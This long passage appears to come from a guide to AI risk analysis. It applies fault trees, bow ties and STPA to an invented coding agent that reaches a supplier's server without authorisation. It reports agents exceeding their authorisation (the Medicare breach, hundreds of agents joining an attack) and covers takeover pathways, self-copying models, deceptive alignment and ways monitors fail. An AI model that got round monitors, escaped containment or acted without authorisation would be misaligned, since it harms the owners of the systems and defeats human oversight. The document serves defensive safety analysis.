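The last two columns give different rankings. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, write that the importance of an event should intuitively depend on its place in the tree and on its probability. Birnbaum's measure ignores the event's own probability, so it gives a high rank to the mistake on the shared list, which is rare. The last column includes that probability, and the monitor rises from fifth place to third. Cutting the chance of wrong access by one percentage point reduces the total twice as much as cutting the monitor's chance of failure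 by one point, but the monitor's failure is twice as likely, so halving either would reduce the total by about 0.0026.

Neither column accounts for how hard each improvement would be. Giving the firewall and the monitor separate address lists might take an afternoon, while building an agent that never attempts an unauthorised action would require progress that no company can simply buy. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand describes the purpose of such measures as a "coarse ranking" of components, which helps people concentrate on the largest contributors and worry less about the smallest. Because the inputs here are guesses, it would be a mistake to use the measures for anything more precise.

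### The same case as an event tree

An event tree for the company starts with the agent's attempt and takes the safeguards in order. Each safeguard that works ends its branch.

| Prevention | Detection | Outcome | Safeguards independent | With the shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Attempt blocked | 0.1710 | 0.1676 |
| Fails | Works | Activity stops within a day | 0.0209 | 0.0205 |
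| Fails | Fails | Activity lasts more than a day | 0.0081 | 0.0120 |

The final row matches the fault tree. The outcomes in the middle row count as successes in the fault tree because the top event did not occur, even though the agent spent up to a day on somebody else's server. These outcomes are more likely than the top event, and some could do serious damage. An event tree shows these partial failures.

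It also shows why dependence is easy to miss. The probability on each branch is conditional on everything that has already happened along it. With the shared list, detection fails in 29% of all cases, and an engineer who tested the monitor on its own would find roughly that figure. But the correct figure for the branch is 37%, the chance that detection fails given that prevention has already failed. It is higher because a failure of prevention makes the wrong entry more likely to be present. An engineer who measured both safeguards perfectly, but separately, would multiply the results and get 0.0095 instead of 0.0120.

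### Barrett and Baum's model

The most detailed published fault tree for an AI catastrophe is in Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016). Its top event is a major global catastrophe, possibly human extinction, that results from an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. The seed AI sets off a succession of increasingly intelligent AIs, known as a takeoff, that ends in a superintelligence with enough of an advantage to dominate the world.

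An AND gate joins the two main branches, and each branch needs three conditions.

| Main branch | Conditions, all of them necessary |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity | Takeoff to superintelligence is possible; people create a seed AI; containment fails |
| It uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail; it does not make its own goals safe; nothing deters it |

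Preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself catastrophic. Somebody who disagrees could delete the second branch, and the top event would then require only three conditions.

Further layers break the conditions down. A seed AI could come from a new design, a complete emulation of a human brain, or some other source. Brain emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model, so these three steps sit under an AND gate. One new design is a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than people at most things but is talented at coding and AI research. Current coding agents resemble this route more than any other in the model.

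Barrett and Baum connect five interventions to the tree:

- **Review boards** could steer or stop risky projects on each route to a seed AI, and could require containment.
- **Support for safety research** could make every type of attempt at safe goals less likely to fail.
- **Enhancement of human abilities** could help people keep up with a slow takeoff.
- **Confinement**, meaning restrictions in the AI's own hardware or software, could stop a superintelligence from escaping.
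- **Enforcement** by other AIs could also stop an escape.

The model shows interventions using a method from influence diagrams, which add decisions to a network of uncertain events. Each intervention has a separate arrow to every basic event it affects, because its effect may differ from event to event. For example, review boards might work better on a project that needs a large dedicated laboratory than on an AI that emerges from existing networks. Safety research needs 30 arrows because the model has three approaches to safe goals, and each can fail in five ways, either before or during takeoff.

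The model treats each condition as true or false and assigns no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum considered many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The structure alone gives little indication of the size of the risk. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance, given that the others held, the probability of catastrophe would be 1.6%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be 53%.

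Barrett and Baum are also unsure of the logic in places. They list four safety measures that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to later training, and a catch-all for anything else. They don't know whether one measure would be enough or all four are necessary, so they mark the connection "AND/OR?" and suggest calculating the result both ways, perhaps with a probability for each version. Suppose that each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which has a probability of about 6%. If all four are necessary, the probability of failure is about 94%. In this example, knowing which gate is right matters more than refining the 50% figures.

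The paper's discussion of containment has a similar problem, which the paper doesn't flag. It says that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails. The next sentence says that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* the resulting superintelligence is not contained. The second version fits the paper's definition better, because containment could still work after limits on takeoff had failed.

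The speed of takeoff is a common cause that affects both main branches of the tree. According to Barrett and Baum, a fast takeoff leaves people no opportunity to intervene, which makes containment harder. It also rules out one of their approaches to safe goals, in which trainers guide the AI while it is improving. Anyone who adds probabilities to the model should therefore not treat the two failures as independent. The date of the first seed AI also affects both branches. An early one might take off more slowly, which helps containment, but would leave less time to design safe goals.

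### Yes-or-no events in a line

Koessler and Schuett object that trees reduce interacting causes to a line of yes-or-no events. A sample fault tree from Touzet and colleagues, who defend the methods, illustrates this objection. Its top event is an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. Below it are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight to detect them, OR targeting that delivers the material to persuadable voters, OR algorithms that amplify it. Since AND is conventionally evaluated before OR, amplification alone would be enough to destabilise an election. Touzet and colleagues presumably meant that undetected fakes also need some way to spread. But even a corrected tree has to treat a fake as either convincing or not, and an election as either destabilised or not.

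Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, add that trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They studied a generic AI developer whose staff use a coding agent, and reconstructed its safeguards from public documents. In their model, one policy function sets the standards for engineers, the agent's instructions and restrictions, the review rules, and the alert thresholds. Over months, staff grant more exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the number of code changes grows and the review requirements stay the same. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but all of them weaken the safeguards.

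In the running case, suppose such drift raised the four failure probabilities for prevention and detection by half. Without any common cause, the chance of the top event would more than double, from 0.0081 to 0.0173, even though there would be no identifiable moment of failure. Carlucci and colleagues also describe an abrupt version, in which a company upgrades its model overnight but keeps monitors calibrated to the old one. They had no operational data and have not confirmed that either pattern occurs in practice.

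Defenders of the trees can answer part of this criticism well. An event in a fault tree can be a lasting condition as well as a sudden failure, and most of Barrett and Baum's six events are conditions. Probabilities can represent matters of degree, as they did in the drift example. Touzet and colleagues want analysts to model dependence explicitly and to update their estimates with evaluations, incidents and the results of simulated attacks. Barrett and Baum argue that superintelligence, however new, still involves pathways, events and conditions in which people interact with technology, as other technological risks do.

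But all these repairs require the analyst to know about the problem already. A tree can include the effect of the drift once somebody has noticed it, but nothing in the procedure prompts anybody to look for it. A tree also cannot contain a loop. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent's code gradually becomes the baseline against which reviewers judge its later code. A fault tree could include this only as a higher chance that reviewers will wrongly approve code, and it would not show that the chance will keep rising.

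The disagreement comes from an assumption that Jackson and colleagues identify in classical risk assessment, that analysts can specify most failures in advance. They consider the classical methods a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation, because AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their own errors. For credentials, network routes and alerts, the company can probably list most of the failures, so a tree is worth the effort. The pressures on the people who supervise the agent are much harder to list as failures, and a tree that covers only equipment may give a reassuringly low risk estimate because it leaves those pressures out.

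### Safeguards that share a cause

Many AI developers rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, and all ten safeguards fail together with probability 0.0000000001. That probability rises to 0.1 if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case a single safeguard that fails with probability 0.01 would be better than all ten.

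Real safeguards fall in between, but even slight dependence can account for most of the probability that they all fail. If a shared cause with a probability of one in a thousand defeats all ten, the total probability of failure is about one in a thousand, ten million times the figure for independent safeguards. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference, so the company should spend its money on addressing the shared cause or on a safeguard that doesn't have it.

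Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques, which are methods meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, for shared weaknesses. They considered seven conditions in which each technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the techniques need few extra resources to add to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable if an AI behaves well in training but generalises from it in dangerous ways.

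Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the two methods share only the weakness about generalisation. However, Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, and they are unsure what debate would cost.

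The table records theoretical judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, and some of them are unstable. For iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, the table shows no vulnerability to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in their discussion that the AIs may be prone to both. The table also lists shared weaknesses without their probabilities, and two techniques that share one frequent weakness could fail together more often than two that share three rare ones. It is still a useful starting point, because the analyst can use it to identify common causes to add to the tree.

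At the company, the most obvious candidate is the AI model itself. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, a misunderstanding that leads the agent to consider an action acceptable may lead the monitor to accept it too. Carlucci and colleagues point to a less obvious link. A human reviewer often reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and even a careful reviewer may then check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. If the monitor reads the same explanation, one persuasive mistake could mislead both the reviewer and the monitor.

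### Agents that adapt or cooperate

An attacker, unlike a pump, may learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers use the failure of the first 100 messages to design the next. An analyst who assumes that each message is independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

The company's tree assumes that the agent makes only one attempt. Suppose instead that it makes up to three, nobody reacts to the refusals, and each attempt has an independent 14.5% chance of getting past prevention. The chance of the top event, without the shared list, then rises from 0.0081 to 0.021. If the agent learns from each refusal, so that its chances are 14.5%, then 25%, then 40%, the total becomes 0.034. Independence is a strong assumption, since repeating the same request to a correctly configured firewall achieves nothing.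 An agent gains from further attempts only if it tries something different, as a capable agent is likely to do. The simplest control is to suspend the agent after its first refused attempt, which makes the single-attempt calculation valid again.

Cooperation undermines independence between agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

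Suppose the company runs ten agents, each with the original 0.0081 chance of causing the top event. If they are independent, the chance that at least one causes it is about 7.8%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If they always succeed or fail together, both chances are 0.8%. Dependence therefore makes a single success less likely to occur among the ten agents, but makes ten simultaneous successes far more likely. Cooperation can be worse still, because agents that share what they learn may also raise one another's chances of success. If ten simultaneous intrusions would overwhelm the staff who respond to alerts, the company needs a separate tree with simultaneous intrusions as its top event and the agents' ability to communicate as a common cause.

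## Bow-tie diagrams of preventive and mitigating controls

A fault tree for simultaneous intrusions would show how they could happen, but the company also needs to know what its staff could still do afterwards. A bow-tie diagram shows both. The unwanted event is in the centre, with causes and preventive controls on the left and consequences and mitigating controls on the right, so the lines converge in the middle and spread out again. The basic version has no gates or probabilities. Koessler and Schuett describe the method as very popular and comparatively simple, and value it mainly because it focuses on controls.

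### Building the diagram

The team starts with the central event and lists its causes on the left. Between each cause and the centre, it writes the preventive controls that should stop the cause from leading to the event. Then it lists the consequences on the right and writes the mitigating controls between the centre and each consequence.

Fuller versions add two layers. The first covers escalation factors, which are conditions that make a control fail or work less well. If only one engineer answers an alarm, her holiday is an escalation factor, and a deputy is a control against it. The second covers the maintenance, training, audits and inspections that keep controls working. Without these layers, an alarm that nobody has tested for two years looks the same on the diagram as one tested every morning.

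### Choosing the central event

The company's alarm was preventive or mitigating depending on how the analyst defined the event. The same is true of reviewing products before they leave the warehouse, a manufacturing example from Koessler and Schuett. The review is mitigating in their example because the event is a product that does not meet its requirements, but it would be preventive if the event were a customer's complaint.

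People can easily classify the same control differently, as an example from Gipiškis and colleagues shows. Their central event is an AI model providing information on how to create biological weapons. They classify filtering the training data as preventive and censoring the model's outputs as mitigating. But blocking the answer stops the model from providing the information, so output censoring looks preventive for this event. It would be mitigating if the central event were the model composing the answer rather than providing it.

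If the team chooses a late event, there is little room on the right side of the diagram, and the team may neglect what to do afterwards. If it chooses a very early event, almost everything falls on the right, and the team may overlook ways to stop the trouble from starting. Describing the event as something an observer could date helps the team check whether each control acts before or after it.

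### The company's diagram

For the company with the AI agent, the central event is again unauthorised activity lasting more than a day. The details and numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Cause or consequence | Controls | Escalation factors | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause:** old credentials open a supplier's server | Credentials expire; monitor alerts the engineer on call | Credentials last a year; engineer is on leave | Security team reviews lifetimes each quarter; platform team tests the alert monthly |
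| **Cause:** a reviewer approves a request by habit | Agent waits when 20 requests are open; monitor alerts the engineer on call | Managers raise the limit before deadlines; engineer is on leave | Head of review checks the limit weekly; platform team tests the alert monthly |
| **Cause:** somebody runs the agent on an unmonitored test machine | None | – | – |
| **Consequence:** the agent does further damage | Engineer on call revokes its credentials | Engineer is on leave | Platform team rehearses this twice a year |
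| **Consequence:** the supplier's records are wrong | Supplier restores them from backups | Backups made after the intrusion contain the same errors | Supplier tests its backups yearly |
| **Consequence:** the supplier leaves the weakness open because it doesn't know about it | Company telephones the supplier's security staff | Contact list is out of date | Nobody |

The test machine is a cause with no control, so the diagram has an empty space where its controls should be. A team that discussed only its existing safeguards would have no reason to mention the machine.

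The table also shows how much depends on one engineer. The first two causes appear to have four preventive controls between them, but two of the four are the same alert to her. She is also supposed to revoke the agent's credentials, which is the only mitigating control on one consequence. Her absence would therefore remove one control from each of the two causes and leave that consequence with none, which is known in fault-tree analysis as a common-cause failure.

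The contact list is a control that nobody maintains. It probably worked when it was written, but the company won't discover that it has stopped working until it needs to call someone. Putting a name in the last column is easy, but it helps only if that person has time to do the work.

### Published bow ties for AI

Koessler and Schuett sketch a bow-tie diagram for a model that copies itself during or just after training. The causes are that the model has access to suitable software or hardware, or that it persuades people to provide access. The preventive controls restrict access for the model and for the people who interact with it. The possible consequences are that copies cannot be switched off, that staff cannot tell whether they have found every copy, and that nobody notices the event. The mitigating controls they suggest are access controls again, automated detection of copies, and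 incident response plans.

If the event goes unnoticed, nobody will start the response plan, so one of the three consequences disables a control meant for the others. The diagram lists the consequences separately and does not show this dependency. Access controls also appear on both sides of the diagram. If the model copied itself by getting past them, the team shouldn't assume that the same controls will contain the copies.

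The bow tie from Touzet and colleagues has a much larger central event, in which people lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its developers' goals. The preventive controls are simulated attacks to reveal abnormal behaviour, limits on computing power, and tools for interpreting the model's internal workings. The right side shows the consequences, in which the agent pursues its own goals, acquires resources and causes a global catastrophe. The mitigating controls are internationally coordinated shutdown, human oversight and prepared incident response.

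A mitigating control must still work after the central event has happened. Human oversight of the agent is hard to count on once people have lost effective control of it. Oversight could still help if the loss of control is partial or temporary, but the team would need to say what people can still do. The three consequences also look like stages in one sequence, since an agent that pursues its own goals may acquire resources in order to cause the rest. Drawing them as stages would show that a control on the first could prevent the others.

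*Embedding safety in ML development* (Chin, 2022) uses the most detailed set of escalation factors. The hazard is misalignment, where a model has learned an objective its developers did not want. The two causes are optimisation (the ability to push the world towards a chosen outcome) and influence over the world. Preventive controls on optimisation include limits on computing power and designs that stop once a result is good enough. Those on influence include isolating the AI and deciding not to deploy it. After deployment, the mitigating controls are an off switch, a requirement that the AI identify itself as an AI, and corrigibility, the AI's tolerance of being corrected.

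Chin explains how nearly every control can fail. For example, people may let an isolated AI out, better algorithms may achieve the same optimisation with less computing power, and a company that has spent heavily on a model will find it hard not to release it. Chin writes that searching for signs that a model seeks power is "not a barrier per se", because it identifies dangerous behaviour without stopping it. The same is true of the simulated attacks and interpretability tools in Touzet and colleagues' diagram. They prevent something only if somebody acts on the results, so the decision to act should be shown separately on the line.

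Chin compares the controls to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together let less through. But a sufficiently capable AI could escape isolation, resist the off switch and refuse correction, so the controls could all fail together in the case that matters most. Chin acknowledges that none of the measures works against a strong general AI. The diagram is meant for weaker systems whose damage people could have prevented.

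A bow tie can also misrepresent how causes combine. Chin says that a catastrophe of this kind needs misalignment, optimisation and influence together, and that completely removing either optimisation or influence would be enough for safety. A bow tie usually shows each cause as a separate route to the event, which suggests that the team has to block both. A fault tree would join the causes with an AND gate and show that blocking one is enough.

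### Bow ties in interviews with developers

Those three diagrams are illustrations, and none describes the safeguards of an actual product. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) used the method to collect that information from 35 IBM developers on different teams. All had worked on risks in AI agents for users, in fields such as customer support and banking. In remote interviews of about an hour, each developer ranked five risks and then drew a bow tie for one that the team had tried to reduce. The interviewer asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of each control.

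Lee and colleagues group the controls by strategy and don't give separate totals for the two sides of the diagram. The table shows the controls that at least seven developers described. The last column, which is not part of the study, sorts them for one possible central event, in which the agent carries out a wrong action.

| Control | Developers | Side for this event |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, set responses or limited output formats | 15 | Preventive |
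| Checks on the agent's work, often by another model | 14 | Preventive before the action, mitigating after it |
| Backups, monitoring, code review and testing | 14 | Both |
| Traces, notices and source references for users | 13 | Mostly mitigating |
| Filtering of data going in and out | 11 | Mostly preventive |
| Rules on which data and tools the agent may use | 9 | Preventive |
| Choice of model and settings, and better data | 9 | Preventive |
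| Narrowly defined tools, and actions that can be undone | 8 | Preventive, except for undoing |
| Approval or revision by a person | 7 | Preventive |

Most of these controls act before the wrong action occurs. The clearest mitigating controls, undoing an action and switching to a backup, also had gaps. Some actions are irreversible, and one team could not prepare a backup for every tool.

Many of the preventive controls reduce the agent's autonomy. One developer, for example, had replaced a fully adaptable design with a predefined workflow. Twelve developers described trade-offs between safety measures and performance, and one of them said of the agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Engineering effort came up most often, mentioned by 22 developers, and it continued after release because teams had to maintain the controls as new attacks appeared. This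 maintenance forms the upkeep layer of the diagram and competes with new features for the same engineers' time.

Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent. Many filters and checkers run on language models too, and one developer called such a checker "another point of failure". Thirteen said that mature controls did not yet exist, and ten struggled to assess the risks, often because they had no agreed correct answers to test against.

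Fifteen developers also had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be outside their job. One agent relied on a tool with a known vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that built the tool. A bow tie would show that fix as a preventive control, but readers would need a column naming its owner to see that the agent's developers could not make the fix.

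The participants all came from one company and had already worked on these risks, so other developers may have fewer controls. Each participant also chose a risk that the team had tried to address, so the diagrams are a poor guide to risks that nobody has worked on. The results are self-reported, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether the controls worked or whether drawing a bow tie revealed more than ordinary questions would have.

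### The right-hand side in the Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database dates the breach to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and messages tabled in parliament that November, dates it to about 4–5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

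The records make it possible to time several mitigating controls. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, and the dates are Australian.

| Interval | Length | Mitigating control that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Access on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | The developer's detection of what its agents have done |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | Notifying the affected organisation |
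| Email to the first time agency staff noticed it, on 11 September | 35.5 hours | Receiving outside reports |
| First notice to the portal going offline on 15 September | About 4 days | Confirming the weakness and containing it |
| Email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learning of it on 19 September | 9 days | Passing the warning on within government |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the access, and the portal went offline on day 88. Even an instant response from the agency would have shortened the total by less than six days, while faster detection or notification by OpenAI could have shortened it by far more.

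OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs, so it seems no alarm prompted anyone to act at the time. The company attributed the delay that followed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia, which had OpenAI's report to start from and could examine its own server, began its own validation on a Monday and confirmed the weakness on the Tuesday. Checking a report before sending it is reasonable, but this quick confirmation suggests that OpenAI's warning would have been more useful if sent earlier, even if it was incomplete.

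The choice of channel also caused a delay. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's security team checks in a "daily sweep", but nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the manner of notification unacceptable. If a diagram listed the control only as "notify the affected organisation", the email would have counted as a success. The control needs a more exact description, such as reaching a named security officer within a day of discovery.

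OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had taken "actions we did not intend" and that the activity involved several Australian government websites and services. Notification therefore has to reach every affected organisation.

The slow response seems to have done little damage. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or kept its access, and the government rated the impact as low. ITPro reports that the portal holds no individual private or financial data. Keeping such data elsewhere belongs on the right side of a bow tie because it limits what an intruder can take but doesn't make an intrusion less likely, and this is true even though the control was in place before the agent gained access.

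The case would not appear on the invented company's diagram because the access took place within about an hour, and so would not count as unauthorised activity lasting more than a day. The developer nevertheless took weeks to find it. The company would do better to choose the agent's first unauthorised action as the central event of its bow tie. The alarm, the engineer's response and the call to the supplier would then be on the right of the diagram, where the team would have to ask how long each one takes.

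### Separate paths and existing knowledge

Koessler and Schuett object to bow ties mainly because the method assumes a linear chain of causes and ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. They consider it unsuitable for risks such as competition between AI companies. The objection also applies inside one company. Pressure to finish repairs encourages managers both to issue long-lived credentials and to raise the limit on open requests, but the diagram shows these as separate weaknesses on separate lines, without their shared cause.

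Chin raises the same objection and replies that a more accurate model may be so complicated that it distracts from what matters most. This defence is fair when the paths are mostly separate, as they are for a stolen password and a badly configured firewall. A team can also partly fix the problem by writing a shared escalation factor next to every control it weakens, as the company did with the engineer's leave. This doesn't work for a feedback loop, because the diagram runs only from left to right.

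Koessler and Schuett also report that a bow tie often makes existing knowledge explicit rather than producing anything new. They still recommend it because it is quick, helps managers and auditors understand the controls, and may reveal gaps. Making knowledge explicit is more useful when that knowledge is scattered, as it was among the IBM developers who relied on other teams' tools. Chin adds that the exercise at least makes developers think about safety, but warns that it could become a formality if it were required.

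A completed diagram is also useful to attackers, especially if it includes the escalation factors. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to protect such diagrams well. In the running case, that means storing the file where the agent can't access it, since the agent has access to much of the company's documentation and code.

A bow-tie diagram leaves out whatever its participants don't know, which is a particular problem when a control depends on two organisations. Suppose OpenAI and Services Australia had each drawn one before June. OpenAI could have listed an email to the affected organisation, and Services Australia could have listed a daily check of the mailbox. Both diagrams would have looked complete. To discover that a warning could wait a day and a half between them, somebody would have had to trace the message from the sender to a person with the authority to take the portal offline.

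## Control-structure analysis (STPA)

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts trace every order and report in a system. They look for hazards in how people and machines supervise one another, as well as in parts that might fail.

Accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives several examples. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, their sensors produced a false signal of contact with the ground. Such signals were normal, but the software requirements did not include them. The software therefore treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so none of the company's cars could drive off at the other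 end.

The company with the AI agent could have an accident of this kind. Suppose its monitoring team has 8 hours to review an alert, the operator has 10 hours to respond to the team's message, and a manager has 8 hours to approve a shutdown. (These numbers, like the others for this case, are illustrative.) If each takes all the time allowed, the agent stays on the supplier's server for 26 hours. The unwanted event in the company's fault tree has then happened, even though detection has not failed in the tree's terms, since the monitor noticed the activity and nobody ignored the alert.

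Leveson and Thomas therefore treat safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing failures. A controller is a person, team or program that gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. STPA calls a command, such as an order to block an address, a "control action". This differs from a control in a bow-tie diagram, such as a firewall.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

In the first of STPA's four steps, the analyst lists the losses that the people affected want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would cause a loss under worst-case conditions around it, so a dangerous capability alone would not count. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard because engineers can prevent it. The wind direction may determine whether anyone dies, but it is not a hazard because engineers can't control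 it.

For the company, one loss is damage to other people's systems or data. The matching hazard is that the agent is acting on a system without its owner's authorisation. "The engineer is on leave" is a possible cause of the hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming individual causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because it does not specify the dangerous condition.

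The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a constraint. For example, the agent must act only on systems whose owners have authorised it. A further constraint requires the company to detect any breach of the first and stop it within a day. Writing this down exposes the problem with the response times, because the three allowances must add up to no more than 24 hours and nobody at the company is responsible for the total.

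Carlucci and colleagues applied the same procedure to their generic AI developer. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. The backup constraint requires the developer to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what those safeguards can cover.

### Who commands whom

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. In the convention described by VTT, a Finnish research centre, controllers with more authority go nearer the top, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. The table lists the company's structure from top to bottom, with the engineer on call as the operator.

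| Controller | Commands | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Permits or suspends overnight running; approves shutdowns | Weekly summary of alerts and repairs |
| Monitoring team | Blocks the agent's outside connections; tells the operator to act | Network logs and automated alerts |
| Operator | Starts and stops the agent; approves its requests | The agent's reports; messages from the monitoring team |
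| Agent | Logs in to servers; changes files and settings | Responses from those servers |

The agent appears as a controller because it gives commands to servers, although the operator controls the agent. Two weaknesses are already visible. Management uses a summary that may be a week old to decide whether to allow overnight running, and nobody at the company receives feedback from the supplier.

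A missing controller can be as informative as a missing report. Carlucci and colleagues used STECA, a related technique for systems still at the concept stage, to look for such gaps in AI developers' published safety frameworks and the laws that apply to them. They found a named controller with authority to expand a model's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. They also found no one named as responsible for pausing or restricting a model, reporting incidents or assessing catastrophic risk, though the documents mention all of these tasks. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that developers may well have assigned these jobs internally, but an outsider can't check this.

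### Unsafe commands

The third step is to examine how each command could lead to a hazard. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four types: a command needed for safety is not given, a command is given when it is unsafe, a command comes too early or too late, or a command stops too soon or continues too long. Analysts usually include commands given in the wrong order in the third type. The next table applies the four types to one command from each of the company's human controllers.

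| Type | Operator stops the agent | Monitoring team blocks outside connections | Management suspends overnight running |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | The operator lets the agent continue after it logs in to the supplier's server. | The team leaves the connection open after an unauthorised login. | Managers keep the agent running at night although nobody is available to answer alerts. |
| **Given when unsafe** | The operator stops the agent halfway through a change of passwords, which locks out the supplier's customers. | The block also cuts off the channel that staff need to stop a program the agent has left on the server. | Managers suspend the agent while staff are using it to repair the damage. |
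| **Wrongly timed** | The operator stops the agent after 26 hours. | The team blocks the connection before recording where it led, so nobody knows whom to warn. | Managers act a month after a model upgrade that made the alerts unreliable. |
| **Stopped too soon or continued too long** | The operator restarts the agent an hour later with the same credentials. | The team lifts the block when traffic falls, although the agent is still trying to connect. | Managers end the suspension before anyone has tested the new alerts. |

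A stop command can cause harm when it works as intended. If the company revokes the agent's credentials partway through the password change, the half-finished change harms the supplier's customers. The company could avoid this by having the agent make such changes in steps that staff can reverse. The company's bow-tie diagram treated revoking the credentials only as a control that might or might not work, and a team that considered only whether it works would be unlikely to think of this precaution.

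Some entries in the table also conflict. If the monitoring team waits to record every address before it blocks a connection, the block may come too late. The table doesn't show how long the team should wait, but it gives the company a reason to decide before an incident.

### From a late command to its causes

The fourth step is to find out why each unsafe command might be given, and why a safe command might have no effect. Suppose the operator stops the agent too late. The alert might have waited in a queue, the operator might have misread it, or the rules might have required a manager's approval. Even if the operator gives the command promptly, it might not reach a second session that the agent has already started, and faster alerts would not help with that.

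Carlucci and colleagues examined a similar late command, in which a developer's safety team stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful. They describe two ways this can happen without any component failing. The team may see the need to act but have a decision procedure that takes too long, or the signal it needs may be delayed or lost on the way. Both are realistic concerns, because Anthropic and OpenAI say they monitor internal agents after a session has ended. A reviewer might therefore approve an agent's code before the monitor has produced a risk score for the session.

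A developer could check fairly easily whether it has either delay by comparing when each alert appeared with when somebody acted on it.

### An outdated picture of the system

In STPA, controllers act on a process model, which is the set of beliefs they hold about the system. Thomas (2018) explains in *STPA intro* that this model includes the system's current state and the ways that state can change, and that feedback keeps it up to date. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* notes that accidents often happen when the process model is wrong.

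Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly that the switches meant to detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the ground, did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop faster. That would have been the right command if their assumption had been correct, but instead it accelerated the plane, which hit a highway embankment.

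Suppose an upgrade at the company on Friday sends the agent's logs to a new server, but the monitor keeps reading the old one. The monitor receives nothing, so the dashboard shows no alerts all weekend. The operator concludes that the agent is behaving well and doesn't stop it.

The operator's mistake shows that the company has no control that stops the agent when feedback stops. Engineers could add a rule that cuts the agent's outside connections unless the monitor has confirmed within the past hour that it is reading fresh logs. The mistake also suggests a warning indicator, the age of the last reliable feedback. Staff could measure it by regularly making a harmless but forbidden request from the agent's machine and noting when the monitor last reported one. This age would start to rise from Friday evening, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

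The constraint supplies a threshold for the indicator. In the worst case, unauthorised activity begins just after the last reliable feedback. If *A* is the age of that feedback and *R* is the longest time that staff need to respond, the company can be sure of meeting its limit only if

A + R ≤ 24 hours.

The operator has 10 hours and the manager has 8, so *R* is 18 hours and the feedback can be at most 6 hours old. The monitoring team's allowance of 8 hours already exceeds that limit. If the operator could stop the agent without the manager's approval, *R* would fall to 10 hours and the limit on *A* would rise to 14. The company can either speed up monitoring or remove the approval step, and removing the step may well be cheaper.

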